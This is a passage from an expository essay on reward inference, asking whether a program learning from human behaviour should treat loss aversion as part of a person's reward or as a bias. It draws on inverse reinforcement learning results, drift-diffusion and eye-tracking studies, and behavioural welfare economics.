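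- **Algorithm 2** assumes that the person is close to optimal. It simulates an optimal agent in random environments and trains the planner to imitate it. With this planner it makes a first estimate of the person's rewards, and then it adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

The demonstrators were simulated agents in 14×14 grids where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One agent was optimal and five were biased: two discounted hyperbolically, one looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one was underconfident. Adding a noisy version of each gave twelve demonstrators. Each algorithm received 8,000 demonstrations. For Algorithm 1, 7,000 of these came with the true rewards, and it had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. Algorithm 2 received no true rewards, but it received 7,000 additional demonstrations from the simulated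 optimal agent.

Shah and colleagues scored each algorithm by planning optimally with the rewards it had inferred and measuring the true reward earned, as a percentage of the maximum. They also measured how often each fitted model predicted a demonstrator's actions after the grid's walls had moved.

| Method | Reward earned, average of all twelve demonstrators | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
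|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann choice | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Algorithm 1 (some rewards known) | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Algorithm 2 (starts from an optimal planner) | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Algorithm 2 without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Near-exact optimal planner, no network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

On average, both algorithms did better than a network that assumed optimal or Boltzmann choice. Most of the advantage over assuming optimality came from noisy demonstrators. With the near-exact optimal planner, the program got between 96 and 99 percent of the maximum reward after learning from noise-free agents that discounted hyperbolically or misjudged their moves, although it had the wrong model of all of them. It got 8.7 percent after learning from an agent with ordinary Boltzmann noise. In these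 grids a program could do well by finding the best square, and a biased agent that eventually gets there shows which square that is. The biases in the experiment were therefore fairly harmless, and the results may be little guide to a bias that changes which outcome a person ends up with.

Using a network as the planner also lowered the reward earned. When the demonstrator was optimal, the near-exact planner earned 98.1 percent and the learned planners less than 90. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using an approximate planner outweighed the gain from adapting to biases, and they suggested combining learning with existing knowledge of human biases. Better networks could reduce this loss, so a 2019 result is poor evidence about what learned planners can do today.

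Better networks would not help with the failure in the fifth row. Without its optimal start, Algorithm 2 inferred almost worthless rewards, yet it predicted actions better than any other method for all six noise-free demonstrators. It earned the same 2.6 percent from all twelve demonstrators, as expected if the inferred rewards had little to do with what the agents were pursuing. The near-exact planner showed the opposite pattern, with the best rewards and the worst predictions for the optimal demonstrator. Grids often have several equally good moves, which lowers every method's accuracy, but the comparison still shows that choosing between planners by predictive success can badly mislead a designer.

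### Who supplies the known rewards

None of the twelve demonstrators was loss-averse. The experiment also assigned rewards only to squares, so a reward function could not have expressed a dislike of giving something up. One can still work out what the two algorithms would do with Knetsch's students if the reward could also depend on what the agent had held before.

Suppose Algorithm 1 is trained on many people exchanging goods of different values, and someone labels these tasks with the true rewards. If the labels contain only the intrinsic utility of what each person ends up with, owners will trade much less than the rewards justify, and the algorithm will learn a planner with a gain-loss term. If the labels also subtract something for each good given up, the rewards already explain the reluctance to trade, and the algorithm will learn ordinary Boltzmann choice. Both sets of labels fit the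 training data equally well.

The program is then given a new task without labels, in which 39 percent of mug owners trade for a new good. With the first set of labels, it infers that the new good is worth 1.4 and that owners should trade. With the second set, it infers that trading is 0.2 worse than keeping the mug and that they shouldn't. In both cases the program learned a planner from data and applied it correctly, but whoever wrote the labels had already decided whether losing a mug counted as part of the reward.

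Shah and colleagues justified using known rewards by pointing out that we have strong prior beliefs about what people are trying to achieve. This is often reasonable. If someone plans to meet a deadline and then misses it, nobody thinks she wanted to miss it. Prior beliefs help much less with loss aversion, because people who agree on every fact about the mug experiment can disagree about whether an owner who keeps her mug is getting what she wants.

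An experimenter could try to avoid the problem by setting the rewards herself, for example by paying students ten cents a point and training the planner on how they play. She would then know how many points each choice earned, but not whether a student who turns down a favourable gamble is playing badly or avoiding the unpleasantness of losing points. Using the payment rule as the reward function assumes that the refusal is a bias.

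Algorithm 2 needs no labels, but its starting point has a similar effect. It fits the rewards first, while the planner still imitates an optimal agent. If the rewards can include a penalty for giving up a good, they can account for most of the asymmetry, leaving little for the later joint training to fit. The algorithm would then probably end up close to the reward reading. If the designer had started with a planner that already contained a gain-loss term, the algorithm would probably have ended up with the bias reading. Since both readings fit equally well, more training would not push it from one to the other.

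### What a wrong bias model costs

A designer who has settled on a reading can still get the details of the bias wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) ask whether a slightly wrong model of behaviour still lets us infer a mostly accurate reward function, or whether it can ruin the inference. They consider some error unavoidable outside very narrow domains, and they work out exactly how a person's policy may differ from each of the standard models before the inferred rewards become faulty.

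In a single choice, a program that assumes β = 1 when β is really 2.2 will infer rewards that are 2.2 times too large, but it will still rank the options correctly. Whether other errors change the ranking depends on the program's data. Suppose a program treats loss aversion as a bias and is given the correct β of 2.2 and the mug's value of 1. It has data only on mug owners, 61 percent of whom keep their mugs. If it assumes the correct λ of 2, it infers that the chocolate is worth 1.4. If it assumes that λ is 1, it infers that the chocolate is worth 0.9 and wrongly ranks the mug higher. Any assumed λ below 1.2 produces the same wrong ranking.

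Data from chocolate owners would prevent this mistake. Subtracting the equation for *B* from the equation for *A* gives

$$m - c = \frac{A - B}{\beta(3 + \lambda)}$$

so an error in λ changes the estimated size of the difference between the goods but not its sign. If the program assumed a λ of 1, it would put the difference at 0.5, and if it assumed 3 it would put it at 0.33, when the true figure is 0.4. On the bias reading it would recommend the chocolate in all three cases. A balanced experiment can therefore protect a program against quite large errors about how loss-averse people are.

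Even a perfect model of a person's bias may not be enough to recover her rewards. Skalse and Abate proved this in 2025 for people who discount hyperbolically or in other ways that make their plans change over time. Suppose someone gives next-step rewards half the weight of immediate ones and usually turns down an offer. The offer may bring her a reward of −1 now and 1.5 at the next step, which she values at −1 + 0.75 = −0.25. Or it may bring −0.25 now and nothing later, which she also values at −0.25. Her behaviour is identical in the two cases. But a program meant to help her act more patiently, by giving next-step rewards a weight of 0.9, should accept the offer in the first case, where its value becomes 0.35, and refuse it in the second, where its value is still −0.25.

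Their theorem extends this to nearly every environment in which all episodes end within a fixed number of steps. If the observed person and the program weight the next step differently relative to the present, then for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour in her but calls for different behaviour from the program. This is a problem for inferring a person's reward through a bias and then acting on it without the bias, because the two steps always use different planners. Watching the same person in other environments could resolve some cases. For example, if she had to choose between the later benefit and a small payment, her choice would show whether the benefit exists. No such choice would show whether loss aversion is part of a person's reward or a bias.

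Skalse and Abate suggested including prospect theory in later work of this kind. According to their 2024 paper, experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan confirmed that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves.

### When better models do lead to better rewards

Hong and colleagues offer a more hopeful analysis, but they first prove that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, a program's model can be arbitrarily close to a person's true behaviour and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

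In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter θ determines which numbers she likes. The program assumes Boltzmann choice. This is correct, except that when θ is below 0.001 she has an enormous extra attraction to a tiny interval around the number she happened to pick. The interval can be so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly changes. But her pick is far more likely if θ is below 0.001, and because the program's model leaves out the interval, it may infer a completely different θ.

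Real biases are unlikely to be concentrated on exactly the actions a program happens to see, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. They then prove a positive result for better-behaved planners. Roughly, the condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability must be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. This excludes planners in which raising a reward first makes an option less popular and then more popular. Under this condition,

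$$\text{expected squared error in the reward} \ \leq\ \frac{2}{\kappa} \times \text{error in the model of behaviour}$$

where κ measures how strongly concave the function is, and the error in the model is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the person's true choice probabilities and the ones the program assumes.

The guarantee can be very loose. Hong and colleagues also bound the model error for people who discount the future too heavily. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 for the program's model and 0.8 for the person, their upper bound on the divergence is 40. By comparison, the divergence is only about 1.4 when the model assumes that someone chooses evenly among four actions but she always picks the same one.

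Their experiments are more encouraging than the formula, because they gave no sign of a small modelling error causing a large error in the inferred reward. In small grids, they simulated agents that were short-sighted or overestimated their control over where they moved. They also recorded ten people playing a computer game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. As the program's model of these players improved, so did its estimate of where the pad was.

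None of the simulated biases was loss aversion, but the mug example is simple enough to check. If we fix the mug's value at 1 and limit the chocolate's value to some range, the gain-loss planner satisfies the condition because a higher value for the chocolate always makes trading more likely. Better estimates of λ should therefore improve estimates of the chocolate's intrinsic utility, as they did in the calculations above.

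However, the bound does not establish which reading is right. If the reward parameters are *m* and *c*, the two readings have zero model error between them and the same parameter values, but they differ by 0.6 on what a mug owner gains by trading for chocolate worth 1.4.

A designer could instead make the reward for trading itself the parameter to be inferred, but then the size of the error would depend on whether loss aversion is reward or bias. Take goods of equal value and a program that assumes Boltzmann choice. If the reward reading is true, the program makes no error. If the bias reading is true, keeping and trading are equally good for an owner. Given those true rewards, the program's model predicts that half of the owners will trade, but only a tenth do, a divergence of 0.37. The program then infers that trading is worth 1 less than keeping, when the two are worth the same. We therefore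 can't tell which error the program has made without first choosing a reading. Hong and colleagues leave such ambiguity out of their analysis by assuming that the data determine a unique true reward. This assumption is easy to accept in the landing game, because the experimenters told people where to land.

### What identification rests on in 2026

Recent work has made the necessary assumptions more explicit but has not removed them. Rawat and Rust's August 2026 survey describes how econometricians explain apparently random choices. They assume that each person picks the best available option given everything she knows, and that her choices look random only because the observer knows less. On this account, the tenth of mug owners who trade aren't making mistakes. They may be hungry, or already have too many mugs. Because the other nine-tenths are also assumed to be choosing rationally, any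 gain-loss term that explains their reluctance to trade has to go into the reward.

More data would only increase the program's confidence. The largest published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to fit a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences. If drivers disliked leaving a route they had already started, researchers could measure that dislike very precisely with so much data, but the data would not show whether a navigation app should respect the dislike or try to overcome it.

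Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without a specific model of how people choose. Instead, someone declares an upper limit ε on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible reward. The program keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits:

$$\text{best possible reward} - \text{reward the demonstrator earns} \ \leq\ \varepsilon$$

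Each additional demonstrator can only rule out more reward functions. Kim and colleagues prove that, if the demonstrators vary enough, the program can come close to the set of reward functions that an optimal demonstrator would have revealed, even if none of them is close to optimal. They also construct cases in which two common methods, one based on Boltzmann-like choice and the other on ranking the demonstrators, keep a fixed error, while the error of their own method can be made as small as one likes. They ran experiments on grids and on fine-tuning large language models, which often relies on feedback from human raters of uneven quality.

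The guarantee requires that the declared limits do not rule out the true reward function. In the mug example, this requirement can decide between the two readings. Suppose again that the chocolate is worth 1.4. On the bias reading, the 61 percent of mug owners who keep their mugs each give up 0.4, so the average shortfall is 0.24. On the reward reading, the 39 percent who trade each lose 0.2, and the average shortfall is only 0.08. A designer who declares a limit of 0.15 therefore excludes the bias reading. Goods of equal value can have the opposite result. Owners then lose nothing on the bias reading, whatever they do, while on the reward reading the tenth who trade lose 1 each, for an average of 0.1. A limit of 0.05 for this group would exclude the reward reading. (Kim and colleagues rescale all rewards so that they add up to 1, which changes some of these numbers but not the comparison.)

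The designer can't find the right limit by studying the owners' choices more closely. A shortfall is the difference between what people got and the best they could have got, and she must decide whether giving up a mug counts as a loss before she can calculate it.

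## Evidence from how the decision is made

The methods described so far infer what a person wants from what she does, without using information about how she decides. Observing how an owner decides to keep her mug might reveal whether she is acting on a preference or on a distortion of one. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this possibility in an appendix to the paper in which they prove that behaviour alone is not enough to identify preferences.

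### Two reasons to call a bet

In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and must call his bet or fold, and the hand ends either way. She has a full house of kings and tens, which only four tens would beat. Bob is unlikely to hold both remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls the bet.

Alice may want to win money and be using the odds to guess Bob's cards. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win a big pot, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand, but both lead her to call because each is paired with a different way of guessing Bob's cards.

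Now suppose we could read Alice's mind as a short computer program. The program might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if the chance is above one half, which would suggest that she wants money. Or it might estimate the chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half, which would suggest that she wants Bob to win.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. If the number labelled "chance of winning" in the second program were really Bob's chance of winning, the program would run exactly as before, but Alice would be trying to win the money and treating Bob's confidence as a bluff. Philosophers use the term "symbol grounding problem" for the task of working out what such internal symbols refer to. It is harder for a brain than for a program because nobody has labelled the brain's variables.

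In practice, we could watch Alice play other hands, especially one where she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that we could usually learn what she wants this way, but point out that we already make many normative assumptions when we interpret other people like this.

### What response times add

Psychologists can't directly observe how a person reaches a decision, but they can time it. The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick choices between two options, predicts how long each choice should take. In this model, a person considering a gamble gathers noisy evidence for and against it. Her running total of evidence starts at a point *z* and drifts at an average rate *v*. She accepts the gamble if the total reaches the boundary at *h* first, and rejects it if the total reaches the boundary at −*h* first.

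Zhao, Walasek and Bhatia (2020), in *Psychological mechanisms of loss aversion*, applied the model to gambles with an even chance of winning *G* or losing *L*. They let the drift rate be

$$v = \alpha + \beta_G\, G - \beta_L\, L$$

A person can then be reluctant to gamble for three reasons. She may weigh losses more than gains, so that λ = β<sub>*L*</sub>/β<sub>*G*</sub> exceeds 1. She may attach the same penalty to accepting whatever the stakes (α below zero). Or she may start closer to rejection, before she has looked at the amounts (*z* below zero).

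With a neutral starting point and noise of standard size, the probability of accepting is

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2hv}}$$

This is Boltzmann choice with β = 2*h*, if *v* is the difference in value between the options. The model also predicts that accepting and rejecting the same gamble take equally long on average.

Response times can distinguish a biased starting point from a drift towards keeping, even when both produce the same choices. Suppose 10 percent of mug owners trade. An owner with a neutral start and a drift towards keeping could produce that figure, and her trades would take as long, on average, as her decisions to keep. An owner with no drift who starts 80 percent of the way from neutral to the "keep" boundary would also trade 10 percent of the time. But because she starts much further from the "trade" boundary, her trades would take on average about five times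 as long as her decisions to keep, excluding the time needed to read the offer and press a key.

### How loss aversion divides

In the first of two experiments by Zhao and colleagues, 49 people each made 200 decisions about gambles with gains and losses between $1 and $10. They rejected 71.5 percent of the gambles, and on average accepted only when the gain was more than 1.75 times the loss. Rejecting took 1.30 seconds and accepting took 1.72.

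A starting point near rejection would explain why rejections were faster than acceptances, but so would ordinary loss aversion if the rejected gambles were easier to judge. Zhao and colleagues therefore adjusted decision times for the amounts at stake. The fastest decisions were still the most likely to be rejections, and their model could reproduce this pattern only with a biased starting point.

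For the group as a whole, the estimates were a λ of about 1.5, a fixed penalty close to zero, and a starting point 21 percent of the way from neutral to rejection. With these estimates, an even chance of winning $7 or losing $4 has a slightly positive value. Someone with a neutral start would accept it about 58 percent of the time, and the biased start lowers this to about 47 percent. The starting point also explained most of the variation in how often different people accepted gambles, with a correlation of 0.88, while λ was hardly related to acceptance.

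*Loss Aversion Reflects Information Accumulation, Not Bias* (Clay, Clithero and colleagues, 2017) reports nearly the opposite result from a card game whose risks the players did not know in advance. The most loss-averse third of players had a lower drift rate than the others, but the same starting point. The two studies used different tasks, so their results need not conflict, but they suggest that the split measured in one setting may not hold in another.

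A 2020 study by Feng Sheng, Michael Platt and co-workers added eye tracking. According to the University of Pennsylvania, 94 people wore eye-tracking headsets through two rounds of 100 gambles. People who gave more extra weight to losses looked at the losses longer, whereas people more inclined to refuse gambles had wider pupils when they accepted one.

Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) later applied the same method to the exchange asymmetry itself in *The art of the deal*. They had 64 people respond to 100 offers as buyers of lottery tickets and to the same 100 offers as sellers. On average, the participants bought 40 percent of the time and sold 47 percent. As with Knetsch's mugs and chocolate, fixed rankings would make the two figures add up to 100 percent, but they add up to 87.

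In the fitted model, people gave a ticket about 1.24 times as much weight when selling it as when buying it. In both roles, they also started slightly nearer to not trading, with buyers at 0.47 and sellers at 0.52 on a scale from 0 (choosing the money) to 1 (choosing the ticket). People differed widely. About 61 percent had both biases, while 23 percent started nearer to not trading but gave the ticket more weight as buyers.

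When Sheng and colleagues fitted a similar model to the choices alone, the estimated bias against trading disappeared, so the response times had supplied information that the choices lacked. However, the participants were exchanging tickets for money, and people may behave differently with a mug they plan to use.

### From the process to the reward

These results suggest a way to settle how much of a person's loss aversion a program should respect:

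1. Measurements of the decision process can show how much of her loss aversion comes from the starting point and how much from the valuation.
2. A lean in the starting point is a bias.
3. Extra weight on losses in the valuation is part of her reward.

If all three premises are true, the program can correct for the starting point and keep the rest of the loss aversion. For a typical participant in the first experiment by Zhao and colleagues, it would accept a gamble when the gain was more than about 1.5 times the loss. That is between the participants' own threshold of about 1.75, which the reward reading would keep, and the threshold of 1 that the bias reading would use.

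The first premise is plausible, but the estimates depend on the drift-diffusion model being roughly right, and other influences can look like a biased start. Sheng and colleagues mention an eye-tracking study in which the effect of where people looked first could be mistaken for a starting-point bias if the model left it out. They checked for this effect in their own data and found that it explained little.

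Pupil size is a less reliable guide. *Pupil-linked phasic arousal predicts a reduction of choice bias across species* associates widening pupils with changes in how evidence accumulates, so widening alone doesn't show that someone has overcome a biased starting point.

### Whether a biased start is a mistake

A lean that exists before a person has seen the stakes can be a sensible response to experience, although the second premise seems natural because the lean can't be a response to the stakes themselves. Zhao and colleagues point out that the drift-diffusion model describes a statistical procedure that reaches a chosen level of accuracy in the shortest time. If one answer is usually right, the efficient procedure starts closer to that answer.

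The second experiment, with 101 people, tested whether starting points adapt to the gambles people see. One group saw mostly attractive gambles, with gains of $6 to $15 and losses of $1 to $10. The other group saw gains of $1 to $10 and losses of $6 to $15, so the loss was larger than the gain in 85 of the 100 possible combinations. The first group started 7 percent of the way towards rejection and the second group 32 percent.

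Someone who expects bad offers saves time by leaning towards refusal. This tendency belongs in the planner, but it isn't necessarily an error. It becomes one if it persists when the offers improve. Even the group with attractive gambles leaned slightly towards rejection, and participants in both experiments showed the tendency within their first 25 decisions, so they had probably brought it from everyday life. A habit of refusing unfamiliar deals may serve people well outside the laboratory, where strangers rarely offer favourable bets.

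A starting point can also reflect what someone wants. A recovering gambler who has resolved never to bet again will strongly favour refusing before she sees any amounts. A program that corrected her starting point and accepted the favourable bets would be working against her. Similarly, a student may quickly choose "keep" because she has decided not to hand back gifts, and her response time would look the same as if she had kept the gift out of inertia.

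### Whether valuation is free of distortion

The third premise has a more basic problem, because response times are also behaviour. As in the mug example, moving the extra weight on losses from the reward to the planner leaves the total unchanged. Here the total is the drift rate, so both readings predict the same choices and response times. Response times can separate the starting point from the valuation, but they cannot show which part of the valuation is reward.

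So the third premise needs support from elsewhere. Valuation, as these models measure it, changes with things that seem to have little to do with a person's interests. That makes it hard to support the premise by arguing that valuation is where the brain represents what she wants.

The two groups in Zhao and colleagues' second experiment were offered 25 of the same gambles. People who had mostly seen attractive gambles accepted 13 percent of these, compared with 35 percent for people who had mostly seen bad ones. The average estimate of λ was 2.11 for the first group and 1.03 for the second, although the second group also had a fixed penalty for accepting. It is hard to believe that losing $8 matters twice as much to someone because the other gambles in the experiment were better. A defender of the third premise could say that people judge a loss against what they are used to, but then the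 reward function the program learns would last only about as long as the experiment.

Clay and colleagues' result also raises a problem for the premise. They interpret the low drift rate of the most loss-averse players as slower uptake of information. Slow uptake is not a preference, even though it affects the drift rate and not the starting point.

Attention may also distort valuation. In *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention*, Pachur, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues (2018) propose that loss aversion can be understood in terms of how people divide their attention. If someone weights losses more heavily only because she looks at them longer, λ partly measures her attention.

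Sheng and colleagues found that people gave a lottery ticket only about three-quarters as much weight while looking at the price as while looking at the ticket. The difference between sellers and buyers therefore depended on what each was looking at:

| Buyer looks at | Seller looks at | Seller's weight on the ticket, relative to the buyer's |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Ticket | 1.61 |
| Ticket | Ticket | 1.26 |
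| Price | Price | 1.22 |
| Ticket | Price | 0.95 |

The gap was largest when buyer and seller both looked at what they stood to lose, and it vanished when both looked at what they stood to gain. When both looked at the price, the result was also statistically compatible with no gap. If the extra weight on a loss is part of a seller's reward, it is odd that it appears and disappears depending on where she looks on the screen.

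There are two good replies. First, the participants chose where to look, so sellers may have looked at the ticket because they already valued it more. Sheng and colleagues think the causation runs in both directions, since some gap remained even when buyer and seller both looked at the ticket. Second, *The attention–aversion gap* reports that people attend more to losses than to gains even when their choices aren't loss averse, which suggests that they can examine a loss carefully without giving it too much weight.

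*Attention and range-normalized sequential integration in aversive value-based choices* (Eum, Gonzalez and Rangel, 2026) shows that the values inside such a model can be far from anything a person wants. Participants chose between two lotteries that could only lose money. In the usual model of attention, an option counts for less while a person isn't looking at it. If two options are each worth −1 and the ignored one counts for about half, its value becomes about −0.5, which should make it more attractive. Under this model, people should therefore favour whichever option they look at less.

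When both lotteries could only lose money, people still favoured the one they looked at longer, just as strongly as when both could only win money. The result held in a second sample that Eum and colleagues had set aside to check it. The best-fitting explanation is that people judge losses against a reference point near the worst outcome on offer, so a smaller loss registers as slightly good. This works for choosing the smaller loss, but a reward function that copied these values would count losing $6 as something a person likes when she could have lost $10, and a program using it might arrange for her to face such losses.

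A defender could revise the third premise so that only valuation under undistorted attention counts as reward. This requires a standard for undistorted attention, and the table lists several candidates. Even a standard that seems neutral, such as looking equally long at the gain and the loss, may not suit every decision, because someone deciding about an operation may be right to spend most of her time on the risks. Eye tracking can measure how she divides her attention, but it can't determine which division counts as undistorted.

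### Traders, brain damage and the search for a value signal

Other researchers have tried to change the decision process instead of only measuring it. In a 2009 experiment, Peter Sokol-Hessner and co-workers asked people to think about gambles as a professional trader would, treating each one as part of a larger portfolio. Their choices became less loss averse. In 2010, Benedetto De Martino, Colin Camerer and Ralph Adolphs reported that people with damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, showed far less loss aversion for money than other people.

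Both findings are evidence that loss aversion depends on emotion, or at least on something that a change of perspective or an injury can reduce. They are weaker evidence that it is a bias, because these people, like experienced dealers, may have stopped minding losses that others really do mind. Damage to the amygdala can also reduce fear of real dangers, but that doesn't mean healthy people are wrong to fear them.

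It is also uncertain whether either change affected valuation. Zhao and colleagues list the amygdala study among many papers that explain their findings through λ, and they warn that such work may have attributed effects of the starting point to λ.

The chemical evidence is unclear for a similar reason. *The Psychological and Neural Basis of Loss Aversion*, a review article, links the extra weight on losses to norepinephrine, a chemical messenger involved in arousal. Sheng and colleagues treat pupil size as a partial sign of activity in the same arousal system, but in their data it was associated with the bias against trading, not with how people valued losses.

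Even if better measurements resolved these disagreements, Alice would still need to know what an internal signal represents. Neuroscientists often identify a value signal by finding brain activity that tracks people's choices. In one influential study that Zhao and colleagues discuss, researchers correlated brain activity with how often people rejected gambles and interpreted the result as showing where the brain encodes λ. A signal found this way will reflect whatever drives choice, including any biases, so if people's choices are loss averse, the signal will be too, whether or not they want what they choose. To count as evidence for the reward reading, the signal would have to match something other than choice, such as how much a loss hurts when it happens.

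## Settling the question by unframed or reconsidered choices

A designer can't tell from an owner's choices, or from measurements of how she makes them, whether her loss aversion is part of her reward or a bias. The designer therefore has to add a premise about what counts as her reward. Economists have mostly looked for premises that still rely on choice, because they would rather defer to the person than to an expert's view of her interests. The designer could trust every choice she makes, only the choices that don't vary with what she owns, or the choices she makes after seeing that her earlier ones conflict.

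### Taking every choice at face value

The simplest premise is that a person wants whatever she chooses, in the circumstances in which she chooses it. In Reck and Seibold's notation this premise is π = 1, and it yields the reward reading. If the mug is worth 1 and the chocolate 1.4, a mug owner scores 1 for keeping the mug and 0.8 for trading it, so a program built on this premise will not trade her mug.

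In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim prefers to define welfare in terms of choice itself. He argues that economists run into serious conceptual difficulties when they try to infer a person's underlying objectives or measure her well-being directly. Defining welfare by choice avoids assumptions about her objectives that may be impossible to verify.

Nobody applies the premise quite literally, though. When the goods are equally valuable, a tenth of owners trade, and those who read loss aversion as reward treat these trades as mistakes. A designer who assumes Boltzmann choice has already decided to count random variation in behaviour, but not regular variation, as error.

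The premise also leaves part of the reward undetermined. Suppose we subtract 5 from both of the mug owner's rewards, so that keeping is worth −4 and trading −4.2. She behaves exactly as before, because she only compares options open to her as a mug owner. Her choices therefore can't show whether she is better off for having been given the mug. Reck and Seibold fill this gap by assuming that the gain-loss term is zero at the reference point. The gap matters for a program that decides what to give her or what to lead her to expect, but not for one that only responds to offers.

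### Ruling ownership out of the reward

A designer might instead assume that what a person owns at the start does not affect what she wants to end up with. Economists call this an exclusion restriction, an assumption that a variable affects one part of a model but not another. For example, an economist studying how buyers respond to the price of wheat may assume that rainfall affects the harvest but not people's appetite for bread. When the price rises after a drought, any fall in purchases is then a response to the price. In the mug example, the restriction lets ownership affect the planner but not the reward.

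Let *d* be the reward for ending up with chocolate minus the reward for ending up with a mug. Let *b*<sub>*m*</sub> be the planner's push towards keeping for mug owners, and *b*<sub>*c*</sub> the same for chocolate owners. If the chocolate is worth 1.4 and β is known to be 2.2, choices show that keeping beats trading by 0.2 for mug owners and by 2.2 for chocolate owners. So

$$-d + b_m = 0.2, \qquad d + b_c = 2.2$$

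Adding the equations eliminates *d* and gives *b*<sub>*m*</sub> + *b*<sub>*c*</sub> = 2.4. This sum is the total bias, and we can calculate it without knowing what either good is worth.

However, the observations show only that ownership shifts choices by 2.4. A designer who made the opposite restriction, letting ownership affect the reward but not the planner, would find the same 2.4 and attribute all of it to what people want. The exclusion restriction makes the bias identifiable only by assuming that the shift is a bias. If the shift had been zero, both designers would have agreed that there was no loss aversion, but no other value could show either of them to be wrong.

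Even with the restriction, these two equations don't determine *d*. If the planner's bias is equally strong in both groups, *d* is 1. If the program relies on the choices of people who own neither good, *d* is 0.8. If it uses the gain-loss formula that generated the example, *d* is 0.4. The chocolate is worth more than the other good at all three values, so the differences don't matter for a free swap, but they do matter if the swap costs the owner something.

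Exclusion restrictions are more persuasive in some other cases. For example, in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Köszegi and Rabin consider people who bet as if a fair coin were due to come up tails after a run of heads. Suppose a woman prefers a bet that pays $9 on tails to one that pays $10 on heads. She might think tails is more likely, or a dollar might be worth more to her when the coin lands tails. If we rule out the second possibility and treat her as risk neutral over such small sums, she must think the probability of tails is above 10/19, or about 53 percent, which is a mistake because the coin is fair.

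This argument has the same form as the one about mugs and also depends on a premise about what she wants. But hardly anyone would claim that the coin changes what a dollar is worth to her, and her belief can be compared with the correct probability. With the mugs, many people would say that giving up something they own does matter to them, and there is no known true value of *d* to check that against.

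### Correcting for loss aversion in medicine

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker applied a restriction of this kind in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (2001). Analysts often measure how good a state of health is by asking people about a gamble. A patient with a chronic illness might say that she would accept a treatment only if it had at least a 90 percent chance of curing her, with death the only other outcome. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, standard theory puts her present health at 0.9.

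If she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains and takes her present health as the reference point, her answer means something else. Let *U* be the value of her present health. She gains 1 − *U* if the treatment works and loses *U* if it kills her, so at the point of indifference

$$0.9\,(1 - U) = 2 \times 0.1 \times U$$

which gives *U* ≈ 0.82. Bleichrodt and co-authors also correct for the way people weight probabilities, which this calculation leaves out. In their experiment, two methods of measuring utility that had disagreed before the corrections agreed afterwards.

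That agreement is good evidence that prospect theory describes how people answer such questions, but not that the corrected figure is the one to act on, because the reward reading predicts the same answers and the same disagreement between methods. A doctor relying on the corrected figure would recommend a treatment with an 85 percent chance of a cure and a 15 percent chance of death, since 0.85 is more than 0.82, even though the patient has said she would refuse it. Bleichrodt and co-authors suggested using corrected utilities when analysts can't discuss the biases with the person, so they saw the corrections partly as a substitute for asking her to reconsider.

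### Comparing choices under different frames

A more cautious designer could look for conclusions that hold however the experimenter hands out the goods. Economists call a feature of the situation a frame if it may affect what people choose but isn't supposed to affect how good the result is for them. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose that, roughly, one option is better than another for a person if she never chooses the other when both are available. They show that any welfare criterion that draws finer distinctions than this one must sometimes overrule choice.

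If we ignore random slips, an owner in the mug example trades only when the other good is worth more than 1.5 times her own. Suppose we treat ownership as a frame and apply Bernheim and Rangel's criterion. When the chocolate is worth 1.6, everyone ends up with it whatever they started with, so the criterion ranks it above the mug. When the chocolate is worth 1.4, mug owners keep their mugs and chocolate owners keep their chocolate, so the criterion ranks neither good above the other. People who own neither good choose the chocolate, and both readings imply that they are right to, but the criterion still doesn't rank it above the mug, because mug owners choose differently.

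Under Boltzmann choice, every option has some chance of being picked, so a criterion that requires people never to pick an option would not settle any case. The designer has to decide how rare a choice must be before it no longer counts.

She also has to decide whether ownership is a frame. In an earlier paper, *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim and Rangel note that one could view some such conditions as characteristics of the objects people choose, and that their framework works either way. If "chocolate, after giving up a mug" is a different object from "chocolate", mug owners and chocolate owners never face the same choice. Their choices can't conflict, so the framework takes them at face value, as the reward reading does.

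Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, learn more from the data by focusing on people who would choose the same thing under every frame. Their approach can be applied to Knetsch's figures if his groups had similar tastes and ownership only ever pushes people towards what they own. The 11 percent of mug owners who traded would then have chosen chocolate in either group, and the 10 percent of chocolate owners who traded would have chosen the mug in either. The other 79 percent would have kept whatever they received.

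Among the consistent 21 percent of students, 48 percent prefer the mug. The share for the whole class could be anywhere from 10 to 89 percent, depending on what the other students want. Goldin and Reck point out that recovering a whole population's preferences requires knowing how those preferences relate to people's sensitivity to the frame. If the two are unrelated, 48 percent of the whole class prefer the mug. Given how few students traded, that is reasonably close to the 56 percent of Knetsch's free-choice group who took the mug.

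This calculation applies the exclusion restriction again, since it assumes that students who choose whatever they own have a preference that ownership hides. It has no category for a student who simply wants to keep what she has been given.

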